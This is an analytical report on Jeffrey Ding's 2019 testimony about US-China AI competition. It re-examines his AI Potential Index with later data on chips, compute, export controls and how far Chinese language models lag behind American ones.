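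Ding told the commissioners that China was not "poised to overtake" the United States in AI. He attributed much of the opposing view to what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People used the term AI for anything from branches of mathematics to drone swarms, so a claim that one country led in AI had no definite meaning and almost any figure could seem to support it. His example was a 2018 House subcommittee white paper, which warned that China's growing investment in AI threatened American leadership but cited only China's total research spending as evidence.

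The AIPI has a similar problem, because it combines phone users, chip sales and start-up funding in one score. In his testimony Ding offered no overall score. He divided AI capability in three ways and compared the two countries separately on each:

- *Inputs and outputs.* Inputs include researchers and money, and outputs include papers and patents.
- *Layers of the industry.* The foundation is the software and tools that developers build on. Above it are technologies such as speech recognition, and then finished products such as smart speakers.
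- *Subfields.* Computer vision, which interprets images, and natural language processing, which deals with text, are examples.

### What the numbers showed

These are the main figures from his testimony.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed abroad as well | 4% | 32% |
| Citations per AI paper in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
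| Share of the world's AI practitioners | 13% | 26% |
| Share of the world's AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Companies among the 20 software firms that spent most on research in 2018 | 3 | 12 |
| Share of open-source AI software whose main developers are in the country | 13% | 66% |
| Facial recognition patents in 2017 | 900 | Fewer than 150 |
| Military patents on autonomous or unmanned systems, 2003–2015 | Fewer than 100 | More than 700 |

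China had published more AI papers than the United States every year since 2006, and its patent office had received the most new AI patent applications since 2014. Ding used both figures to argue that quantity was misleading. The average American paper in 2016 had more than twice as many citations as the average Chinese one. He also cited a study that found subsidies had inflated China's patent counts by more than 20 percent.

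Filing abroad costs money, so a company that does it probably values the invention. But the decision also depends on where the company sells. A firm whose only customers are Chinese police departments has little reason to seek an American patent, however good its software is. Japan's rate was 40 percent, higher than America's, and Ding did not suggest that Japan was ahead in AI. The gap between China's 4 percent and America's 32 percent is too large to ignore, but it doesn't directly measure quality.

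Ding also corrected his earlier figures for AI talent. In 2018 he had used a count by Tencent's research institute as his figure for AI experts. In 2019 he called the same people "practitioners", who could apply existing AI software to a problem. For experts, who could lead a project and do basic research, he used a count by the Canadian company Element AI. Putting the new figures in the AIPI would have lowered China's score from 53 to 46 percent of the American score.

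The 2 percent figure is probably much too low, because Element AI relied heavily on LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn was far less popular in China than in the West. Researchers at Tsinghua University ranked China sixth in the world for top AI talent, which supports Ding's view that China had fewer leading researchers than its total numbers suggested, but not a gap of twenty to one.

Ding's figures for company research cover research of every kind, not just AI, as he acknowledged in a footnote. They include almost US$15 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet. He had just pointed out the same problem in someone else's work, although a software company's research budget is a better guide to its AI work than a whole country's is. Government figures measured AI spending more directly and showed a smaller gap. China's industry ministry planned to spend US$950 million a year on AI projects,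 and the US government had spent US$1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

The division into layers helps explain why observers disagreed. Those who watched start-ups saw rapid growth in China, where more than half of all the AI companies ever founded dated from 2014 to 2016. The American lead was clearer in the foundation layer, which the public rarely sees. Ding took the open-source figures from a white paper by China's industry ministry, with contributions from Baidu, Huawei and Peking University. These organizations had no reason to exaggerate American strength.

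Toner gave the commissioners a reason to think that a country benefits from making open-source software, even though anyone can download it. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were by far the most popular software for developing AI, and she argued that both companies grew stronger as researchers around the world used their software. A Chinese laboratory could copy the code, but doing so would not displace the two companies. Kania added that the Chinese government was trying to compete by setting up its own platforms.

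The last two rows are simple patent counts, which Ding had told the commissioners to distrust. If many Chinese patents have little value, that may be true of some of the 900 in facial recognition. The military figures also end two years before the 2017 plan.

Almost everything in the table describes a single year or a total up to some date. This is good evidence that the United States was ahead when Ding spoke, but weaker evidence that China would not overtake it, because forecasting that requires growth rates as well as levels.

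### What Ding recommended and what the commissioners asked

Ding's first recommendation was to avoid haste. Since the United States was ahead, it had time to assess capabilities properly, and he suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995. He also wanted the government to put more effort into strengthening American AI than into blocking Chinese investment, for example by helping research cross the "valley of death", where promising ideas fail to become products sold on a large scale.

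Finally, Ding urged Congress to work on reducing accidents and unexpected effects of AI instead of trying to "maintain supremacy over China". This recommendation was closest to the Oxford group's original concern. But he also told the commissioners that safer development would help the United States to "maintain our existing advantage". He made the case for safety in terms that people worried about China could support, which meant accepting that the United States should try to stay ahead.

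Commissioner James Talent, a former senator, asked whether Ding and Kania contradicted each other. Ding had written that American innovation in military AI "laps the rest of the world". Kania had written in her testimony, CNAS's *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the Chinese army wanted to surpass the American one and was directing its modernisation towards that goal. Both denied they disagreed. Kania said military research was opaque and did not show up as readily in patents. Ding deferred to her on the Chinese military, but said he liked "hard metrics" and that arms makers often patented the components of secret systems.

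Toner suggested that Ding had studied what China could do and Kania what it hoped to do. That is a fair account of their work, but it left the commissioners to decide which mattered more. Talent also worried that China would let Americans develop the technology and then steal it. He invited any witness who thought this was no concern to say so, and none did.

Another commissioner, Michael Wessel, feared that foreign governments would steal American data. Ding replied that the value of data could change. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had simulated millions of miles of its driving data, and if that became common, China's larger number of phone users would matter less. He added that American researchers often gained access to data on Chinese patients through university partnerships and published papers based on it. This example was somewhat weakened when Ding confirmed,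 in answer to Wessel, that they could use such data only under the Chinese government's controls.

Thea Lee, who co-chaired the hearing with Robin Cleveland, asked whether there was a moment after which it would be too late to respond, and whether anyone would recognise it beforehand. Kania advised her to watch talent, where she thought China might have a major advantage in 10 or 20 years. Toner doubted that there would be a clear turning point, since AI could be seen as the next stage in a long improvement of software. She also called American immigration policy a "self-inflicted wound".

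Ding said that breakthroughs in research and in commercial use could come at different times, and that the steam engine had taken 80 years to have its full effect. His answer was reassuring about the pace of change, but he did not tell Lee how secure the American lead was, which she needed to know before accepting his advice to take time.

### The argument with Kai-Fu Lee

Ding had already challenged the best-known forecast of Chinese success. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* for the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018. Lee had led Google's business in China before founding an investment firm there. He predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and using AI.

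Lee thought that deep learning had been the one great breakthrough and that most of the difficult research was over, so success now depended on entrepreneurs and large numbers of competent engineers. He also argued that once a country had enough engineers and computing power, the amount of data decided whose systems were best. China was strong in both entrepreneurs and data, and its weakness in basic research would matter less.

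Zwetsloot and colleagues answered both steps. They wrote that deep learning had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations and that these were still coming, so laboratories that did basic research would keep finding things that companies focused on products would miss. They accepted that China had more data but argued that most data is useful only for questions close to its subject. For example, records of what Chinese people read can help an app choose news stories for them but would not help guide a missile.

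They were right about research, since the language models that later transformed the field came from laboratories that kept improving their methods, first in the United States. Their point about data was sound for the systems of 2018, but language models have since learned a wide range of tasks from general text.

They also thought Lee exaggerated what the Chinese state could achieve with money. Other analysts had cited China's US$150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of strength, but the fund had invested only US$12 billion in four years. Samsung had spent more than twice that on its chip business in 2017 alone.

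Zwetsloot and colleagues credited Lee with saying that the United States had a "decisive advantage" in many business uses of AI and a large lead in self-driving cars. Seven months later, Ding made the same two claims to the commission in almost the same words. The claims are more convincing as admissions by Lee, who expected China to catch up, than as separate findings by Ding.

The reviewers' deeper objection was to the effect of books like Lee's. He had warned against treating AI as a contest that only one side could win, but press coverage concentrated on his prediction of a Chinese victory. Before 2016, a Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results, and by the time of the review it gave more than 50,000. Such counts are rough, but the increase is too large to be an accident of the search engine. The reviewers worried that fear of losing would lead governments to field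 accident-prone weapons or spread dangerous abilities by mistake. They supported more money for basic research and action against illegal transfers of technology to China, and did not ask Washington to stop competing.

### Rival estimates in Washington

The review quoted Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt had much more influence in Washington than a doctoral student at Oxford. When Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, he became its chairman. Robert Work, who had joined him in calling for an American strategy in 2017, became vice-chairman.

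In its interim report of November 2019, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worried that America's role as the world's leading innovator was under threat. The first part of its *Draft Final Report* (2021) is titled "Defending America in the AI Era". In its final report in March 2021, the commission concluded that China could overtake the United States within ten years if trends did not change. This conditional forecast is compatible with Ding's finding that the United States was ahead in 2019.

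Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international conflict, was more alarmed. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, he set out to "sound an alarm" about the prospect of China overtaking the United States in applying AI over the next decade. He wrote that he had been working with "a prominent leader in the technology industry". Harvard's Belfer Center published a version in 2020 that named Schmidt as co-author. Allison's warning was about using AI, whereas Ding's best evidence was about research and basic software, so both could be right.

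Schmidt was therefore involved in three of the best-known warnings, so they should not count as three independent judgements. The sceptics were also a small circle. Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot wrote together, and two of the three AI witnesses at the 2019 hearing had worked with the same Oxford group.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours the wider use of data and AI, published a separate index in 2019. It used 30 measures, including how many companies had adopted AI, and gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. China's score was 73 percent of America's, compared with 53 percent in the AIPI. Both indexes put the United States ahead, but the narrower gap in the Center's index would have given an American official much more cause for concern.

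### Who noticed, and what changed

Journalists took up Ding's work quickly. By the time of the hearing, *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg News and *MIT Technology Review* had cited it, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography of him. Three days after the hearing, Air Force Times (2019) quoted his statement that people had "hyped" China as an AI superpower. In July, Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented him as an opponent of the "conventional wisdom" that China was close to leading the world. More than a year after the 2018 report, its main conclusion was still a minority view in the press.

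Ding's ChinAI grew from more than 4,000 subscribers at the time of the hearing to more than 12,000 by February 2023, including leading policymakers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023). Ding later put the number at more than 17,000. The commission invited him back in 2023 to speak about how China trained its workforce. That September he appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee alongside Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*.

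Officials invited Ding because they thought he was worth hearing, but that doesn't show that he changed anyone's estimate of China. The best test is to compare how the commission's members described the threat before he spoke with how they described it five months later.

In her opening statement at the June hearing, Thea Lee said that technologies such as AI could give America's adversaries "asymmetric advantages", meaning ways for a weaker force to offset stronger conventional weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019) listed the hearing among those it had held for that year's report. The finished report repeated this main warning in November. TechNode (2019) quoted it as saying that Chinese AI could undermine America's economic lead and "provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare".

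The commission's report included weaknesses like those Ding had described. According to TechNode's summary, the commission reported that China lacked talent compared with the United States and that its chipmakers were largely inferior. Ding may have influenced those points, but so may Kania, who had told the same hearing that China faced "major limitations" in key technologies. The commissioners seem to have accepted much of the sceptics' detail but seen no reason to change their conclusion.

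Other briefings for Congress gave more attention to China's intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) calls China a leading competitor in military AI and cites its 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. That goal can be stated in one sentence, but Ding needed several tables to explain his estimate of China's capabilities, and he concluded that the situation was less dramatic than readers might suppose.

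The release of DeepSeek's R1 did far more to change estimates. Less than three months later, in April 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the company. Thierer (2025), from the free-market R Street Institute, titled part of his statement "China Has Caught Up" and said that he was "stunned". Members of Congress could try the chatbot themselves, but they could not directly test a measure such as a share of highly cited patents.

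Ding's colleagues may have had more lasting influence through the institutions they joined. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford group before becoming director of strategy at CSET. Zwetsloot, who also worked at CSET, later helped found the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. CSET introduced all three AI witnesses at the 2019 hearing as its own and republished Ding's testimony.

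This network gave the sceptics regular access to officials, but its members did not all agree. Kania, who also belonged to CSET, was more worried about China than Ding was. Even a sympathetic summary could obscure Ding's argument. CSET credited him with showing China's "comparative success in adopting business applications", although he had testified that the United States was well ahead in many of them.

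There is little sign that the testimony changed policy. Congress did not revive the Office of Technology Assessment, and the government did the opposite of what Ding had advised about supremacy.

### An American lead as a reason to race

Great-power competition became the organising principle of American foreign policy during Donald Trump's first administration, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Democrats used similar language. In late 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised debate that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China". A Carnegie Endowment article quoted his remark and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

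The language became stronger still after Trump returned to office. Transformer reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended the inauguration in January 2025 and the next day told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". Trump called for American "dominance" in AI in an early executive order, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. That July the administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

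One explanation, that Ding failed to persuade people that China was behind, fits the commission's report and Yang's remark but not much of what advocates of tougher policies say now. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood 2026), a witness from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute called China a "fast-following adversary" with ambitions greater than its abilities. Two months later, in *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told senators that export controls were important for "preserving" American advantages. Both assumed an American lead, as Ding did.

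Technology companies make the same argument. Anthropic's head of national security gave the Senate a statement titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), and that title presupposes American leadership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that export controls are essential to slow China down and ensure that the United States wins, according to an essay in Fortune (2026).

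So a second explanation is more convincing. Many people accept that the United States is ahead but draw a different conclusion from it than Ding did. He thought that a lead gave the country time to be careful. Others want to protect the lead, and his evidence could help them decide how, whatever he recommended. The AIPI showed that China was weakest in chips, the area that export controls later targeted. Nothing suggests, though, that officials needed Ding to find this out, since the Chinese government had admitted the weakness in its 2017 plan.

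Belief in a narrow gap can lead to the same policy. In his letter, Wang warned that Chinese capabilities were surging and that America could fall behind, and he asked for a national effort to win. If policymakers see both a comfortable lead and a shrinking one as reasons to race, measuring the gap better was unlikely to stop them by itself.

The goal of winning doesn't determine what the government should do. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used it in May 2025 to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while Amodei used it to argue for keeping such chips from China. A government could adopt both positions, since they concern different buyers.

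Ding's case for patience depended on the American lead lasting, which his figures for 2019 could not show.

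## The index's inputs measured again

Since 2018, the American lead has grown in AI computing power and private AI investment, and has probably shrunk in research. The index is not useful for comparing the two countries on data, because the number of phone users was never a good measure of it.

### Chip sales and computing power

Ding measured each country's share of the semiconductor market by the sales of companies based there, which gave China 4 percent of the world total and the United States 50 percent in 2015. By the same measure, American companies made 53.4 percent of sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). Chinese companies made 6 percent, according to TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the industry. Both countries gained share from the rest of the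 world. China's share grew by half, but the American share rose by more percentage points, so the gap widened slightly, from 46 points to 47.

China's semiconductor trade association reports a much larger figure. It put the industry's 2025 revenue at US$240 billion, almost double the 2020 figure, which would be 30 percent of the US$796 billion in world chip sales. But as TOP创新区研究院 explains, the association adds up the revenue of design firms, factories and packaging firms, so it can count one chip three times. China's strength is in manufacturing, with more than 26 percent of the world's foundry capacity but only about 6 percent of revenue from finished chips, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026).

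The research group Epoch AI tracks AI chips, which none of these figures measures separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI compute and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that customs records show where most advanced AI chips go, because almost all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. In the first half of 2026 the American share rose to 78 percent. China had 18 percent of the chips by number, so the average chip there provided little more than half as much compute as the average chip worldwide.

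*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and Ding's old group GovAI, adds up the performance of individual supercomputers. It gives similar shares, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The difference between this 15 percent and the other study's 10 percent is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the two studies counted different things.

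Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and the 10 percent share of the world's chips leaves that out. Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's total.

### What export controls did

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia and its rival AMD responded with weaker chips designed to comply with the rules. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and a rule in January 2026 let officials approve sales case by case. The rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). By December 2026 the United States had tightened its policy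 again. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes new restrictions, with more legislation on the way.

These decisions matter because China can't yet make enough chips itself. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls.

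Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent, a common unit for comparing AI chips, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Epoch AI checked the total by estimating it both from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and from the trade in smuggled chips inside China. The two ranges overlap substantially.

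Trade records suggest the same. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded US$3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion in server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China.

The amount of smuggling shows that buyers can evade the controls, but also that the controls work to some extent, since few buyers would take the risk if they could get the same chips legally. The controls probably kept China's share of compute lower than it would otherwise have been. The size of this effect is uncertain because Epoch AI's data on compute shares begin in 2022 and China was already far behind in chips when Ding measured it.

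Huawei, China's main AI chip company, can't replace Nvidia soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI processors need very fast memory beside them, and Huawei doesn't have enough. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined lead of about a hundredfold. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

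The controls also gave Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese tools. By 2025, 35 percent of the equipment they bought was domestic, up from about a tenth three years earlier, according to TOP创新区研究院. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, also finds that Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share but remain weak in lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects China to have advanced lithography machines by 2030. Zeiss, a German optics company, expects the most advanced kind to take about 15 years. Huang didn't specify that kind, so the two forecasts may be compatible. Both companies also have commercial interests at stake.

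Ding wrote in 2018 that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Eight years later he looks right, though a forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong. He underestimated how much would depend on US policy. He described American limits on processor sales and on Chinese takeovers of chip companies, but not a general ban on selling China the best AI chips.

He also reported a more precise goal, which China's science ministry announced in October 2017. It was to build an AI chip by 2021 that would beat Nvidia's M40 by 20 times in performance and energy efficiency. It is unclear whether the project succeeded, but success would not have been enough to catch up with Nvidia, which kept improving its chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip in its large data centres, has about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about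 2.5 times the H100's performance.

### Horinger and the use of Huawei's chips

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on each building from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Then they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

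That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right.

Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 also makes China as a whole look further behind than it is. Since 2022 China has acquired about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, while Horinger has only a fourteenth as much as Colossus 2. Chinese compute seems to be spread over more, smaller sites. This is a handicap mainly for training very large models, which works best with many chips in one place. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

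Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and four times as many 14 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI projects 141,000 in early 2028. China's share of world compute can stay small despite growth like this because American companies are also building quickly.

Chinese laboratories plan to use many more Huawei chips. DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT for a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If the chip performs as Epoch AI assumes it does at Horinger, that many chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much computing power as Horinger has.

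It is less certain whether laboratories will use Huawei chips for their most demanding training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers can train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim to have trained a single model on 50,000 Chinese chips is technically plausible. Even if each of those chips matched an Ascend 910C, the cluster would have less than half of Horinger's capacity.

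Chinese demand for these chips is strong. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A year and a half earlier, much of China's new computing capacity was idle, according to reports that Haag cites. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because some of the idle centres may have had the wrong chips or been in the wrong places.

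### Did phones ever measure data?

In 2018 the number of phone users was a rough guide to one kind of data, the records people create when they shop, pay and watch videos. Such records help a company recommend products or place advertisements, which is what much of the commercial AI of the time did. The number of phone users has much less to do with the public text that language models learn from, because a Chinese developer can train on English web pages without having any American customers.

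The number of phones also doesn't measure developers' access to the data. Researchers at Tencent and CAICT complained in 2017 that if the government did not open up its data, many AI applications would become "water without a source, a tree without roots". Two months later the government issued a standard on personal information that one American analyst judged stricter than the European Union's privacy law. Opening government data, or fully enforcing that standard, would have greatly changed the data available for AI without changing the number of phones.

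Ding also cited a forecast that China would hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. Replacing the phone figures with this forecast would raise China's score by 2.5 points, but most stored data is probably useless for training. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* is more helpful, crediting China with a "maturing data environment" and listing limited access to advanced chips, but not data, among its weaknesses. China probably has enough data to compete, but that is a much weaker claim than the phone figures imply, which is that it has almost four times as much as the United States.

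### Researchers and original ideas

Newer research counts don't fit easily into Ding's index. His conference figures counted every co-author of an AAAI paper. *The Economist*'s count of researchers at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), is based on where each paper's first author works. If a paper's first author works in Beijing and four co-authors work in California, the newer method counts the paper as Chinese, while Ding's source would have recorded four American contributions and one Chinese. Replacing the AAAI figure with a NeurIPS one would change the score even if the research had not changed.

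The gap has probably narrowed all the same, since the American share of conference authors was already falling before 2018. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future judged that China's supply of AI talent was improving but still insufficient, and that the United States probably kept its historical advantages. MERICS counts a large talent pool among China's strengths. These assessments point in the same direction but don't measure how much China has improved.

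Ding described Chinese algorithm development in 2018 as high-quality but "still lacking in fundamental innovation". He relied partly on a study showing that American and British research had more influence on other scientists. According to MUFG, American patents and publications still get significantly more citations worldwide than Chinese ones. China also files less than 10 percent of its patent applications abroad. However, filing abroad is only an indirect sign of quality, and older papers tend to have more citations because they have had longer to collect them.

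Some Chinese writers share Ding's view. Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises Huang Ping's argument that China is at a disadvantage in going from "0 to 1" (inventing something new) and better at going from "1 to 10" (developing and selling it). Huang therefore thinks huge state spending on basic research is uneconomic, and would rather the government used its buying power to create markets for AI products. His argument depends on comparative advantage, so it could be right even if Chinese scientists were making important discoveries, as long as China was better still at commercial development. Ding's description was fair in 2018, but neither citations nor Huang's argument can establish that it is still true.

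### Companies and money

China's commercial score in 2018 depended heavily on one unusually good year for start-up funding. By May 2025, according to Recorded Future, total private investment in Chinese AI was far below the American level. Central government funding was probably only a little below it, much as in the figures Ding gave Congress in 2019.

Revenue gives a similar impression. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue depends on prices as well as use, so the Chinese companies may have a larger share of AI use than of AI revenue. But the estimate shows that American companies have far more income to spend on chips and researchers. A count of AI companies, another of Ding's measures, would not reflect this difference, since it gives OpenAI the same weight as a start-up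 with five employees.

### The new score

The table below applies Ding's formula again. Each cell gives China's percentage of the world total, then America's. The middle column updates chip sales, and the last column also replaces FPGA funding, the weakest of the hardware measures, with AI compute. The update has no current figures that match Ding's definitions for the other six measures, so it uses his old values. The results therefore show only the effect of changes in hardware, not a full score for 2026.

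| Measure | 2018 report | Chip sales updated | Compute replaces FPGA funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor sales | 4 / 50 | 6 / 53.4 | 6 / 53.4 |
| Funding of FPGA makers | 7.6 / 42.4 | Old value | AI compute since 2022: 10 / 72 |
| Mobile phone users | 20 / 5.5 | Old value | Old value |
| AI experts | 13.1 / 26.2 | Old value | Old value |
| AAAI presentations | 20.5 / 48.4 | Old value | Old value |
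| AI companies | 23 / 42 | Old value | Old value |
| Investment in AI companies | 6.6 / 43.4 | Old value | Old value |
| Equity funding of AI start-ups | 48 / 38 | Old value | Old value |
| **Score** | **17.1 / 32.5** | **17.4 / 33.0** | **17.7 / 36.7** |
| **China as a share of the US score** | **53%** | **53%** | **48%** |

Updating chip sales changes almost nothing. Using compute makes more difference, but nearly all of that difference comes from a higher American score. Data would now have to count 6.2 times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries' scores to be equal, compared with 5.25 times in 2018.

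A five-point change may seem small when American compute is seven times China's, but compute makes up only an eighth of the index.

The next table shows how much the missing figures could matter. Each row starts from the last column above and changes one or two more things. Except in the rows on smuggling and data, the changes are assumptions chosen to test the index, not estimates of the current position.

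| Further change | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise China's share of compute to 15% to allow for smuggled chips | 18.3 | 36.7 | 50% |
| Leave out data | 16.9 | 47.0 | 36% |
| Give both countries the same research score | 20.2 | 34.1 | 59% |
| Return China's share of start-up funding to its 2016 level | 14.6 | 36.7 | 40% |
| Equal research scores and 2016 start-up funding together | 17.2 | 34.1 | 50% |
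| Exchange the two countries' research and commercial scores | 26.6 | 27.7 | 96% |

The smuggling row assumes that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total and that Epoch AI's 10 percent excludes all of them. The effects of equal research scores and a return to 2016 funding would almost cancel out in the index. It could therefore still give "about half" today even though research had converged and investment had diverged, so it makes sense to look at the drivers separately.

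The last row shows the result if China had overtaken the United States in both research and business, with each country taking the other's old scores. The United States would still be slightly ahead because of its chips. With Ding's original hardware figures, the same swap would have put China ahead, 26.1 to 23.6.

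## How far behind Chinese models have been

The AIPI did not measure how quickly Chinese laboratories matched American models. Researchers measure this lag by choosing a capability, such as a score on a programming test, and counting the months from when an American model first reached it until a Chinese model did.

An index score of half can correspond to different lags, depending on how fast resources grow. Suppose that the quality of a country's best model depended only on its resources, and that China always had half as much as the United States. If American resources doubled every six months, China would be six months behind. If they grew tenfold every year, China would be less than four months behind, and if they grew by 20 percent a year, it would be almost four years behind.

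Test scores are also hard to convert into months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore represents six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

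Most published figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A laboratory worried about Chinese competitors catching up needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to reach today's American level. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the forward-looking lag is a forecast and therefore much less certain.

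### Twenty-six models and GPT-3

Ding first estimated how far behind Chinese models were in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), written with Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University. They studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, choosing the most significant by number of parameters and training compute. They recorded who built and paid for each model, what data and chips it used, how it scored on tests and who could use it. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read discussions on Chinese social media.

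In an interview with *Asterisk* in June 2023, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, about one and a half to two years later. The published survey gives no number of months and says only that the best Chinese models were "not far behind". Its data support several answers:

- *Size.* Huawei's PanGu-α passed GPT-3 in number of parameters in April 2021, after 11 months.
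- *Test results.* The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a world record on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, in July 2021, after 14 months.
- *Training compute.* Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, used slightly more than GPT-3 in October 2021, after about 16 months.

Model size was the worst guide to how far behind Chinese models were. Huawei stopped training PanGu-α early, after using about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3. A record on one set of tests is also weak evidence of the wide range of abilities that made GPT-3 important. Ding's estimate is reasonable and fits the compute figures best, but many of the 26 models had been trained and tested only in Chinese, so matching them with GPT-3 took some judgement.

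In their survey, Ding and Xiao also found that WuDao 2.0, which could make China appear to be ahead, was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the largest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced WuDao 2.0 in 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language reports described it as a single model that could do everything from writing to predicting the shapes of proteins.

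### What Ding said in 2023

Ding told *Asterisk* that the most consistent Western mistake was to overestimate Chinese AI, and gave WuDao as an example. He thought Chinese labs were behind partly because they had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment. In his view, a Chinese company would pay for something like GPT-3 only after someone else had shown that it worked. He also made three narrower claims, which have not held up well.

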